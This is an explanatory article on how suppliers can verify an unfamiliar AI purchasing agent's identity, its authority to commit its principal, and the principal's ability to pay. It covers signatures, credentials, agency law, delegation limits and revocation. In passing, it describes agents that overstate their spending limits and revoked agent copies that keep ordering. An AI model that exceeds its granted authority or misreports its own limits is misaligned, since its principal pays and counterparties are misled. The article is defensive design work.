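# Checking an unfamiliar AI agent: whom it acts for, what it may commit to, and whether its principal can pay

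## What a stranger needs to know about an AI agent

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that acts for someone else, for example by ordering goods or negotiating a price. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and whoever deals with the agent is the counterparty. At first contact, the two sides don't have the account, contract and payment record that regular trading partners rely on, or a shared login service that could confirm either side's identity. The counterparty must decide how far to trust the agent's messages from the messages themselves and whatever it can look up.

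Take a firm with $100,000 in the bank and a purchasing agent. The agent writes to a supplier that has never heard of the firm and asks for $80,000 of servers on 30 days' credit. If the supplier ships and the money never comes, it has lost the servers and finds out a month later. Refusing credit to every stranger would cost it customers, since terms of 15 to 90 days are, according to Proofpoint's *NET RFQ*, a security company's study of purchasing fraud, the most common in business. So it has some questions to ask:

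1. Is this the agent it claims to be?
2. Whom does it act for?
3. May it commit them to this order?
4. Can they pay?
5. Will they pay?

A yes to any of these questions leaves the next one open. The agent may run on a purchasing service that the supplier knows, and the messages may really come from that service, but any of its thousands of customers could have given the instruction. The agent may work for the firm, but only to collect quotes or spend up to $25,000. A manager may have approved the whole $80,000 on Monday, but if $60,000 in wages leaves the account on Friday and nothing comes in before the invoice falls due, the firm won't have enough to pay it. And a firm that still has its $100,000 on day 30 can dispute the invoice, delay payment, or just not pay.

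Engineers already separate some of these. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), lists fourteen kinds of claim that agent protocols tend to conflate. It has separate entries for who is acting, who authorised the task and what authority they delegated, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes authentication, which confirms who an entity is, from authorisation, which determines what it may do.

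Neither scheme covers whether the principal can pay. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that organisations expecting agents check who sent the agent, what that person allowed, and what the organisation's own limits are, but none of these checks covers ability to pay either. Loosemore writes mainly about citizens and consumers, and a shop that takes payment at the till has little need to check a customer's finances, but a supplier selling on credit needs to know whether the customer can pay.

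Whether the firm *will* pay is a different sort of question from the rest, because nobody can certify a decision that it will make in 30 days' time. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) defines trust as an expectation that the other side has both the competence and the willingness to do what it promised. A bank can certify the firm's balance, but that bears only on competence. The supplier has to guess at willingness from the firm's past conduct, or else attach a penalty to non-payment.

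The answers must also all concern the same party, and real suppliers lose money when they don't. The FBI's 2023 warning to vendors, *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities*, describes nearly the same case as the one above, with people instead of AI agents. Criminals used email addresses that resembled those of real US companies to order computer hardware and other goods in bulk. They asked for 30 or 60 days' credit and supplied fake references and fraudulent tax forms. The vendors discovered the fraud when they tried to collect payment.

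Proofpoint's researchers answered such requests by posing as suppliers with lax finance departments. The credit applications they received gave a real company's tax number and DUNS number, an identifier that credit agencies use for businesses, and sometimes its articles of incorporation. A supplier who ran a credit check on those details would correctly learn that the company could pay, then ship the goods to a thief. The credit check lacks what Bu calls binding, the link between a claim and the particular party or transaction it applies to. The FBI advises calling the company's main line, never a number from the email. That is sensible for one $80,000 order but hard to keep up when agents place thousands of orders a day.

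### Signatures and credentials

The usual way to confirm who sent a message without a phone call is a digital signature. The sender's software creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key and the text of the order to compute a number, the signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the text. If someone changes $80,000 to $90,000 on the way, the check fails. *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US standards institute NIST, says a signature assures the recipient that the claimed sender signed the information and that nobody changed it afterwards. A signature can also help a recipient with an unpaid invoice because, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can show it to a third party as evidence of who signed.

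Many agents log in with only an API key, a secret string that the client and the service both know, and anyone who copies it can pass as the agent. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders in which 46 percent still used shared API keys for their agents. In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, Trevor Butterworth of Indicio, which sells digital credentials and so has an interest in the matter, compares such a key to a hotel room key, because the hotel can tell that the key opened the door but not who was holding it.

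Signatures also depend on mathematics that may prove weaker than expected. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so a supplier cannot tell whether its own signature scheme is affected. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, two of which cover signatures. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that, three days earlier, the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to list everything they run that depends on digital signatures, among other things. Anyone building signature checks for agents now should make the algorithm easy to replace.

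Even a valid signature only ties the order to a key, and at first contact the supplier does not know whose key it is. A credential, which is a statement about someone digitally signed by its issuer, can identify the key's owner. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web's standard format for such statements, describes the roles involved. The issuer makes and signs the claims, the holder keeps the credential and presents it, and the verifier checks it. For a driving licence, the issuer is the licensing authority, the holder is the driver and the verifier is the car-hire desk. In the example, a company register could sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to the firm, the agent would carry it, and the supplier would check it. The holder need not be the subject of the credential, so the agent can hold the firm's credential, just as a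 pet owner holds the pet's in one of the standard's examples.

Verifying a credential establishes that it is authentic and current. Sporny and colleagues state explicitly that verification does not show that the credential's claims are true, so the verifier must then decide whether to believe this issuer on this subject. Anyone can be an issuer, so a thief could set up a company and have it sign a credential for a balance of a million dollars, and that credential would pass verification.

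A supplier can check a company register to confirm that a firm exists, and the firm's bank knows its balance. Only the firm knows what its agent may order, so the supplier needs a statement from the firm itself, which signed mandates are meant to provide. Authentication shows only that a message came from the holder of a certain name or key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on the subject and found authentication the most mature part of the field. It found that existing standards partly handle simple delegation, but found nothing adequate for chains in which one agent passes authority to another. It also points out that the same model can give different outputs on the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

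### Why a bare claim carries little information

Suppose the agent just writes that the firm has $100,000 and has approved the order. An honest agent and a thief's agent can both send that message at no cost. Economists call such a message cheap talk.

The sentence does little to help the supplier decide whether to give credit. Suppose the supplier earns $8,000 if the firm pays and loses the $72,000 it spent on the servers if the firm doesn't, and that nine in ten strangers who ask for credit pay. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 8,000 − 0.1 × 72,000, which is zero. Payers and non-payers all send the sentence, so reading it leaves the probability of payment at 90 percent. Now suppose the supplier asks for something that every payer can produce but only one non-payer in twenty can. Of the strangers who produce it, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 99.4 percent, pay, and the expected gain rises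 to roughly $7,560. A message changes the supplier's estimate only to the extent that payers can produce it more easily than non-payers.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) analyzes a market in which agents advertise skills to other agents, through protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), without having to back up their claims. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of hidden quality. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad offer an average price, sellers of good products find it too low and leave, and the average price falls further. An A2A advertisement describes how to call a skill but has no place to state how often the result is right.

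Such advertisements cannot sort good agents from bad. If one advertisement earned more trust than another, every provider would send it, since sending it is free, and it would no longer set any provider apart. Callers would then trust every provider at the average rate. A provider that spent money on reliability would earn no more than one that didn't, so providers would stop spending on it.

A check can rescue the market if it costs poor providers more than good ones. Suppose a poor provider gains *g* by passing as a good one and must spend *c* to keep up the pretence. When *c* is larger than *g*, overclaiming loses money and the two kinds of provider start to behave differently, as long as good providers can still afford the check. Mittal also simulated providers that were right either 55 or 92 percent of the time. When callers took advertisements at face value, reliability fell to 55 percent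 within a few rounds; when *c* was one and a half times *g*, it stayed near 92 percent. The simulation used no language model, and Mittal offers it only as an illustration of the proofs.

Trade credit survives among strangers, but suppliers run checks, and the predicted collapse applies to markets without them. The remedies carry over less well to a supplier granting credit. One of them, reputation, requires lasting identities and repeated dealings, and Mittal concedes that without lasting identities the problem may have no solution at the protocol level. First contact is close to that case, so suppliers must rely more on checks that work the first time.

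Mittal also notes that a claim can be false without anyone lying, which applies to software more than to people. A language model can describe its own abilities confidently and be wrong. Similarly, a purchasing agent could mistakenly report a limit of $80,000 when the firm had set $25,000. Such errors compound when agents work in sequence. If three agents in a row are each right 85 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the end result is right about 61 percent of the time. The supplier may also be using an agent to handle the conversation, and researchers have begun to test how well such agents tell a claim from a proof.

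The firm can make its claim about the $100,000 more credible by doing something costly to fake, by having someone else attest to the claim, or by agreeing to lose money if the claim is false. None of these is fully reliable. A $5,000 deposit shows that the firm has $5,000, but a thief who expects to get $80,000 of servers may be willing to pay it. With an attestation, the supplier has to decide whether to trust the attester. Mittal proposes that attesters publish tests anyone can rerun, which suits a skill like summarising contracts, but a supplier cannot check a bank balance that way. A thief who forfeits a $10,000 bond to get the same servers still gains $70,000.

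### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong sort the mechanisms in agent protocols into six types. Each of the main views on how to make a stranger's agent safe to deal with relies on one or two of these types.

| Basis | What the counterparty relies on | Views that rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | Tying the agent to a legal person; mandates; paying a third party to vouch |
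| Claim | The agent's description of itself | None by itself |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence, such as a signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement holds without revealing the data behind it | Mandates; showing funds |
| Stake | Collateral that the agent's side forfeits if it breaks its word | Locking up money or goods; guarantees from a third party |
| Reputation | Ratings and records of earlier dealings | Public registries and records of past conduct |
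| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Spending caps in a mandate |

The categories overlap, and Hu and Rong count a signed payment mandate as both brief and proof. They describe constraint as a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. A supplier can also impose its own constraints, for instance by shipping only $10,000 of servers at first, and Loosemore argues that such limits protect an organisation when an agent turns up with no evidence at all. A small first order caps the loss, but the supplier learns little about the buyer from it. Several of the fraudsters whom Proofpoint engaged offered to reduce the order themselves to speed up approval.

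The table has no separate row for the law. People who want every agent tied to a legal person use a credential to do it, but they ultimately rely on the supplier being able to sue someone.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would rely on proof and stake for high-impact actions, use briefs for identity and discovery, and let reputation influence the choice of partner but never decide it alone. They reached this judgement by comparing designs on paper, without running experiments. For consequential transactions, they advise setting the stake or insurance by the worst-case loss. For the servers, a stake would tie up about $80,000 for a month, and the firm would lose most of the benefit it wanted from credit. Insurance would cost it only a premium, but it would have to find an insurer willing to answer the same five questions.

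## Tying the agent to a legal person who answers for it

Suppliers already take orders from representatives they know nothing about. When Jane from Acme orders servers, the supplier checks that Acme exists, ships the servers, and counts on a court to make Acme pay. On one view, the same approach is enough for AI agents if every agent has a legal person behind it, meaning a human or a company that can own property, make contracts and be sued. The supplier would then rely mostly on existing law and login systems and need few further checks.

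The argument for making a firm answer for its purchasing agent is that the firm is better placed than the supplier to prevent trouble. The firm knows what it told the agent and can lower the agent's limit or switch it off, which the supplier cannot do. A firm that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to pick a reliable agent and monitor it, so the supplier can leave the model, the instructions and the spending rules to the firm.

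Recourse can also raise the supplier's expected gain. Without it, the $8,000 profits and $72,000 losses cancelled out when nine strangers in ten paid. Suppose the supplier can find a fraction *f* of the non-payers who have the money, and recovers the whole $72,000 from each by suing. The expected gain per order is then 0.9 × 8,000 − 0.1 × 72,000 × (1 − *f*), or $7,200 × *f*, before legal costs. If half of the non-payers are worth suing, that is $3,600, and some of the others may pay because they expect a lawsuit. If the non-payers are all thieves with false names or companies with empty accounts, *f* is zero and so is the expected gain.

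Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue for this approach from the perspective of dispute resolution. McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association and Fisher runs Integra Ledger, a technology company that works with it, so both have a stake in the answer. They point out that an AI agent has no legal existence of its own, so what matters is whose authority it carries and within what limits, and every chain of authority must start with an identifiable human. They write that agreements without recourse are useful only if nobody ever disputes them.

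The law can hold a company responsible for its AI agent's statements when the company's identity is clear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer knew which airline to pursue, but a supplier first contacted by an unfamiliar agent may not know which company it acts for.

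Closing that gap is usually called identity binding. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as authenticating an identity, for example by checking a company's registration papers, and then linking that identity to an agent instance or to its actions. An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own user, history and tools, so the link leads to one customer of a purchasing service rather than to all of them. An attacker can defeat the first step by stealing a company's papers, or the second by copying the real agent's key.

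Binding an agent to a legal person need not make that person's name public. Chan and colleagues compare binding to number plates and suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it when someone needs it for legal action. They expect binding to help courts apply existing law by providing evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal. They also noted that agents dealing with other agents had nothing comparable to user logins.

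### What agency law already settles

Agency law covers when one party's acts commit another. Lawyers use "agent" for any representative, and the rules developed around human representatives. The rules described here are English, but courts in the US, Canada and Australia apply similar ones. Since an AI agent is not a legal person, a court might treat it as the firm's tool rather than its representative. If courts apply the ordinary rules, whether the firm owes $80,000 depends on what kind of authority the agent had.

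Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions. If a manager told the agent to buy up to $80,000 of servers, the authority is express and the firm owes the money. If the manager told it only to keep the data centre running, it also has implied authority to do whatever is reasonably necessary for that, and the two sides could dispute whether that includes buying $80,000 of servers. The supplier usually can't see any of these instructions.

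Apparent authority protects a supplier who couldn't see the limits on an agent's authority. Suppose a firm limits its agent to $25,000 and the agent places an $80,000 order. The firm still owes the $80,000 if its own words or conduct would lead a reasonable supplier to believe that the agent could place such an order, and the supplier relied on them. The belief must rest on something that the firm did, or that someone with actual authority to manage its business did. An agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), so the firm owes nothing if the supplier has only the agent's own message.

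Courts often infer apparent authority from a job title that a company lets someone use. By the same reasoning, a supplier can arguably rely on an agent's authority if the firm names the agent as its buyer on its website or gives it an address on the firm's email domain. The supplier loses this protection if it knows about a limit on that authority or has good reason to ask. An $80,000 order from a company with three employees might be such a reason.

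*Panorama Developments v Fidelis Furnishing Fabrics*, a 1971 English Court of Appeal decision, shows how far the rule can go. Fidelis's company secretary, Mr Bayne, hired Rolls-Royces and Jaguars from Panorama's car-hire business. He wrote on Fidelis's letter paper, signed as company secretary, gave references for the company's credit, and said the cars were for the business while the managing director was away. In fact he used them for his own purposes, and he later went to prison. Panorama sued Fidelis for the unpaid bill of £570 12s 6d.

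Fidelis argued that a company secretary had no power to make contracts for it, and could point to an 1887 judgment that called a secretary "a mere servant". Lord Denning replied that times had changed. A modern secretary regularly makes contracts on the administrative side of a business, such as employing staff and ordering cars. Fidelis had to pay because it had put Bayne in the position that let him commit the fraud.

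A purchasing agent resembles Bayne if the firm really deployed it in that role. The supplier could then collect from the firm even if the agent misled it about the limit. The reasoning doesn't cover an impostor whom Fidelis never appointed, so it would not have helped the vendors in the FBI's warning, who shipped to strangers with lookalike email addresses. It may not cover every order from a real representative either, because Salmon LJ, another of the judges, thought the answer might differ for commercial matters such as buying the goods that the company deals in. So an office-management agent might be able to bind a law firm to an order for servers, but not a company that resells them. The judges in 1971 also knew what company secretaries normally do, but nobody can yet point to a settled custom on what an AI purchasing agent may order.

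An agent's orders can also bind its principal after the principal withdraws the agent's authority. Suppose the firm tells a supplier that the agent buys on its behalf, then cancels that authority on Monday without telling anyone. If a copy of the agent that is still running places an order on Tuesday, the firm has to pay, because the supplier had no way to know. The firm protects itself by giving public notice and contacting the people who relied on the old arrangement. A supplier dealing with the agent for the first time is protected only if it relied on something the firm left in place, such as a web page that still names the agent.

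Under English law, a human who claims to act for a principal implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so. If he doesn't, and the principal isn't liable, the supplier can claim compensation from him, even if he honestly believed he had it. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors went on defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane, which had ended their authority. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs themselves. A human buyer who wrongly told the supplier that his limit was $80,000 would risk the same kind of claim, so he has a strong reason to check his limit before he writes.

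That remedy fails when the agent is software. A supplier can't sue an AI agent, which has no savings or wages for a court to take and may have stopped running an hour after it placed the order. A language model can make the same honest mistake about its own limit that a human agent would be liable for, but the threat of a claim doesn't make it more careful. The supplier might argue that whoever ran the software made the promise through it, but without identity binding the supplier can't name whoever that was.

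### Extending the login systems that firms already use

The fullest statement of the technical half of this view is *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. South argues that an agent asking to read a file or place an order is one more client application, so firms can reuse what they have learned from securing earlier ones. The main tool is OAuth 2.1, the framework behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. The user logs in with a service that both sides trust, and the service gives the app a token, a piece of data that grants only certain permissions for a limited time. South fears that if each vendor invents its own identity system for agents, developers will have to repeat the same integration work and each system will have its own weaknesses.

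OAuth needs additions to suit agents. Many agents now act under the user's own login, so the records can't show whether the human or the software took an action. South recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated the task and the agent that performed it. Firms could also add agents to the staff directory and remove them from it, as they do with employees.

Inside the firm, this would work well. The IT department could give the purchasing agent its own account, restrict what it can do, and later trace the server order to the manager who started it. But the supplier doesn't use the firm's login service and has little reason to trust a token from it. South notes that existing OAuth systems work within a single trust domain, roughly a set of systems under one authority, and may fall short between domains. South also lists trust on first contact among the unsolved problems. One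 shortcut lets any client register itself automatically, but it produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable party.

OpenID Federation is meant to let one organisation's systems verify identities from another's. KYAPay, a protocol for agents that approach a service where they have no account, puts verified identity claims and payment information into one token. If a supplier accepts neither, the firm's login system does not help it check the agent.

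Withdrawing authority is also harder than granting it. An agent can pass part of its authority to a second agent, and some token formats let it do so without contacting the issuer. South finds no clear way to carry a cancellation promptly down such a chain. A firm can reduce the damage from a late cancellation by limiting how many times a token works. It has reason to do so because, under the law on lingering authority, it may have to pay for orders that arrive before the cancellation reaches the whole chain.

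A valid token also doesn't establish who is responsible. Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap" in which current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not whether someone validly granted it legal authority or who answers for it. For example, a junior administrator might have the password needed to issue an $80,000 token but no right to spend $80,000.

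In a dispute, the two sides also need to know which terms and which country's law apply. Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger have launched the Legal Context Protocol for this, with backers that include Google and IBM. It lets agents find the legal terms of a deal, the record of consent and the procedure for disputes, and any organisation with a web server can adopt it. In the example, the supplier would publish its terms and the firm's agent would accept them, so neither side could later deny the terms. The firm would still need to check that the supplier exists, because an arbitrator's award can't be enforced against a company that doesn't.

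### Checking a company's representative

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how banks deal with people who claim to speak for a limited liability company (LLC), and proposes an equivalent for AI agents. The proposal would create algorithmic corporations, or "A-corps", which humans would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its managing agent would hold a private key and could issue narrower permissions to other agents, and a national registry would store the owners, the public keys and the permissions.

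| What the bank or supplier needs to know | How a bank checks an LLC today | How a supplier would check an A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Looks it up in the state register and confirms that it is in good standing | Looks up its number in the national registry |
| Who is behind it? | Identifies the registered agent and managing members | The registry holds the owners' names, which investigators can obtain |
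| Does this representative belong to it? | Contacts those people by phone or in person | Checks the agent's signature against the registered public key |
| May the representative make this deal? | Asks for notarised documents or a board resolution | Compares the order with the limits registered for that key |

The bank's routine can take days. Arbel and colleagues expect the registry check to take a fraction of a second, much as browsers check websites' certificates. If the registry showed a limit of $25,000, the supplier's software would reject the $80,000 order before anything shipped. The firm could also state the limit in a machine-readable mandate, which would not require a national registry.

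A-corps would prevent most disputes over apparent authority. Anything done with an A-corp's valid certificate would count as its own act, and it couldn't argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority. Fisher and McCormack think trust breaks down most often when people know who someone is but not whether that person may act for an organisation. They blame this for most business email compromise, the type of fraud in the FBI's warning. US victims reported losing more than $2.9 billion to it in 2023.

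The registry would not show whether the buyer can pay. An A-corp with $500 could pass every check in the table and order $80,000 of servers. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have put in. Courts sometimes make owners pay when they abuse a limited company, and Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need. They also expect suppliers to refuse large deals with A-corps that have too little capital, but then the supplier must find out how much capital the A-corp has or ask for a third party's guarantee.

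They doubt that enough people would register voluntarily, because some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity and a seller who never asks can later plead ignorance. They would therefore require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check the registration. They suggest that a business that skips the check might share the liability.

Arbel and colleagues also disagree with the simplest version of the view. They think that suing humans will often not be enough, because the owners may be abroad or bankrupt, or may have had no practical way to prevent what their agents did. They want the A-corp's own property at stake, so that the agents running it have a reason to obey the law. Whether the owner could have prevented the act matters more for accidents than for debts. If the agent had authority, the firm owes the price of the servers whether or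 not it could have foreseen the order. The supplier's main worry is an owner that it can't reach or that has no money.

States have started their own identity schemes. As of June 2026, Estonia planned to assign digital identities to AI agents, and China had announced its first national standard for connecting them, according to Biometric Update. The Chinese standard has seven parts and puts all agents under a single identity management system. This would make it easier to tell agents apart, but it might not help a foreign supplier find an agent's owner and collect a debt.

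### How easily a company can hide its owner

All of these schemes assume that company records lead to a real person. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested that assumption in a field experiment, *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International anti-money-laundering standards call on such firms to establish who the real owner is. The researchers randomly varied whether the emails came from apparently harmless customers or from people who looked like a risk for corruption or terrorist financing.

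Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48 percent of their replies, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

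These percentages leave out the providers who never answered, so a single email succeeded less often than they suggest. Some who replied might also have asked for documents before finishing the job. But a fraudster can write to a hundred providers and needs only one of them to do the job.

The experiment is more than a decade old, but it is still easy, at least in the US, to keep an owner's name out of the records. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming don't require the owner's name on the document that creates an LLC, and that, as of January 2026, companies formed in the US didn't have to report their owners to the Treasury.

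A thief can therefore own a company instead of impersonating one. The register would confirm that the company exists, the agent's key would match, and the order would bind a company with nothing in its account. This pushes *f* in the earlier formula towards zero. A-corps would help by making owners disclose their names, although a thief could still use a straw owner, who lends their name to someone else. A company with ten years of accounts and a known address is much harder to fake, so a supplier can rely more on a register entry when it can also check the company's history.

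### What NIST heard

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking companies and agencies how they should identify, authenticate and control AI agents that can use their systems. NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, which reports a conference talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work. Respondents disagreed on whether standards should evolve or change radically, and Galluzzo said that more of them favored evolution. Because the respondents chose to write in, that majority is weak evidence of which approach would work better.

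South's white paper contains support both for extending existing identity standards and for starting again. Existing standards already work inside companies, and starting again would risk the fragmentation that South warns about. Some fragmentation has happened anyway, since by April 2026 Fisher and McCormack counted dedicated agent identity systems from every major cloud platform, with no common standard among them. But agents also pass tasks to other agents and work across company boundaries, and South expects that agents on a much larger scale will require a fundamental rethinking of identity and delegation.

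NIST has so far stayed closer to the evolutionary camp, building on identity standards that organisations already know. Its ten design principles of 27 October would give each agent its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes three separate groups that took up the subject at the Internet Engineering Task Force's meeting in San Francisco, and notes that the standards community has worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades.

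Even with better login standards, lawmakers and courts would still have to settle who is legally responsible for an agent. At the conference where Galluzzo spoke, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against agents' fraudulent online purchases currently comes from credit card regulations, and that long-term trust will need new regulation. An $80,000 order on 30 days' credit involves no card, so it would not have that protection.

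## Signed proof of what the agent may commit its principal to

A supplier may have only seconds to reply to an agent that asks for $80,000 of servers. A phone call works only when someone is there to answer, and a lawsuit takes months. On this view, the agent should carry signed records of its authority, so that the supplier's software can check whether the firm authorized the order before anything ships, and the supplier wouldn't need a court to decide it afterwards.

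Kalyanasundaram, who works at the identity software seller WSO2, gives technical reasons for using signed credentials instead of company logins in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*. A supplier can rely on a buyer's login service only if the two companies have agreed in advance to accept each other's logins. For 1,000 buyers to trade with 1,000 suppliers, they could need a million such agreements, and each buyer's login service would have to be online for every purchase. The service's operator could also record every supplier the buyer deals with. With signed credentials, a buyer gets one credential from an issuer that the suppliers accept, and each supplier can check the signature without contacting the issuer.

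The check could be worth a lot to the supplier, but the benefit depends heavily on how many companies hold the right credentials. In the earlier figures, ten of every hundred strangers don't pay, and the supplier breaks even. Suppose six of those ten are impostors or agents acting without permission. If the check stops those six and every honest buyer passes, the supplier makes 90 × $8,000 − 4 × $72,000, or $432,000, on the hundred strangers. If only half of the honest buyers have the credentials, and the four other non-payers all do, the supplier makes $72,000.

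### The check, step by step

The supplier's software would have to:

1. Find an issuer that the supplier trusts.
2. Confirm that the company exists.
3. Confirm that the named officer may act for it.
4. Follow the delegation chain from the officer to the agent.
5. Confirm that the order falls within every limit in the chain.
6. Confirm that nobody has revoked any part of the chain.
7. Confirm that the approval covers this order and no other.

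A delegation chain works because each grant is a signed statement containing the recipient's public key. In the example, a company register signs a statement that a certain key belongs to the firm. The board uses the firm's key to sign a statement that a manager, identified by her public key, may place orders. The manager signs a similar statement for the agent's key, and the agent signs the order. The supplier checks the first signature with the register's key and each later one with the key in the previous statement. A thief who copies these statements can't sign a new order without the agent's private key.

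The supplier has to trust the register's key before it starts. Kalyanasundaram proposes shared lists of acceptable issuers, but describes who should compile and maintain them as an open problem.

Each party in the chain can pass on some or all of its authority, but no more. If the board allows the manager $100,000 an order and she mistakenly allows the agent $120,000, the supplier's software should still apply the $100,000 limit. Limits on dates, currencies and types of goods work the same way, so the order has to meet every condition that anyone in the chain has set.

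Even a perfect chain of delegation doesn't prove that a particular order is allowed. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) makes this point formally. Delegation may cover a broad class of actions, but a single request in that class can still fail because of the circumstances, the time, or the version of the policy in force.

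Revocation is awkward because a signature the manager made on Monday still verifies after she leaves the firm on Tuesday. Issuers can publish signed lists of the credentials they have cancelled, and the supplier can keep a copy. If it accepts copies up to 24 hours old, an agent can keep ordering for most of a day after the firm has cut it off. The supplier can instead check with each issuer when an order arrives, but then the issuers' servers must be online. If a chain has four issuers and each is offline 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about one order in 250 runs into an outage. The software needs a rule for handling those orders. Bu's draft asks protocol designers to write such a rule for every claim, and to state who checks the claim and how recent the evidence must be.

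For the last step, the software writes the details of the order in a fixed format and computes a hash, a short number that changes if any detail changes. Whoever approves the order signs the hash, so nobody can later attach the approval to a different order. A supplier shipping on credit should check that these details include the delivery address, since the thieves in the FBI's warning wanted the goods.

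### Counting towards a quarterly limit

Suppose the board lets the manager order up to $100,000 at a time and $150,000 a quarter, and the manager lets the agent order up to $90,000 at a time. On Monday, the first day of the quarter, the agent orders $80,000 of servers from one supplier, and on Wednesday it orders another $80,000 from a different supplier.

| Limit | Who set it | Monday's order | Wednesday's order |
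|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 an order | Manager | Passes | Passes |
| $100,000 an order | Board | Passes | Passes |
| $150,000 a quarter | Board | Passes, total $80,000 | Fails, total $160,000 |

Wednesday's supplier can't see the problem in the signed records, because they are the same as on Monday. It would have to know about an order the agent placed with one of its competitors. The agent may not know the total ordered either, because the manager's own orders and those of any other agent she has authorised count towards the same $150,000.

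Someone therefore has to keep a running total. If both orders reach the firm's system in the same second, the system could read a total of $0 for each and approve both. To prevent this, it has to check the total and reserve $80,000 of the limit in a single step, so that only $70,000 is left for the later request. This reserves permission to spend but doesn't set aside any cash.

The firm is best placed to keep the count. Its system can reserve the amount of an order and then sign an approval for that order with that supplier, who doesn't need to see the firm's other purchases. Credentials lose some of their appeal this way, because the firm's system has to be online whenever its agent wants to buy.

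The firm could avoid the live count by giving the agent single-use mandates that each name a supplier, say one for $80,000 and one for $70,000. But it often won't know the suppliers in advance, and it can't transfer any unused part of one mandate's limit to the other. If the agent spends only $60,000 with the first supplier, the second mandate still allows only $70,000, even though $90,000 of the quarter's limit remains.

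### The Provable Authority protocol

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a design that covers nearly all of the seven steps. They are executives at ChainIT, which sells the platform the design runs on, and the paper reports no test results.

Each company keeps an authority record that lists who may act for it, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits, until when, and how many people must approve. Any change creates a new version and keeps the old one, so an auditor can later establish what an agent was allowed to do on a given day. The agent's grant is also a permanent record, but it proves only that someone gave the agent the power. For every transaction, the system checks the current version of the company's record to see whether the agent still has that power.

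When an agent proposes a payment, the system:

- computes the hash of the transaction,
- tests it against the rules,
- checks that nobody has revoked the authority,
- reserves the amount, and
- asks a human if the rules require it.

It then issues a single-use credential that lasts for seconds or minutes. The component that sends the payment recomputes the hash from the actual instruction and stops if the two hashes differ. The agent can propose a payment but doesn't control the bank account.

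Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the limits with a finance director, Jane, who may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets an agent spend up to $5,000 a payment and $25,000 a month. When two $4,000 payments arrive together and only $5,000 of the month's limit remains, the system reserves $4,000 for one and rejects the other. In another example, Jane and a colleague must both approve a $60,000 transfer to an old supplier. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after Jane has approved, the hash changes and her approval is no longer valid.

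The protocol allows cached revocation data only up to the shorter of two age limits, one set by the transaction's risk and one by the company's policy. If the risk level allows 60 minutes and the policy allows 15, a 20-minute-old copy fails. For high-risk transactions, the system has to check revocation status live.

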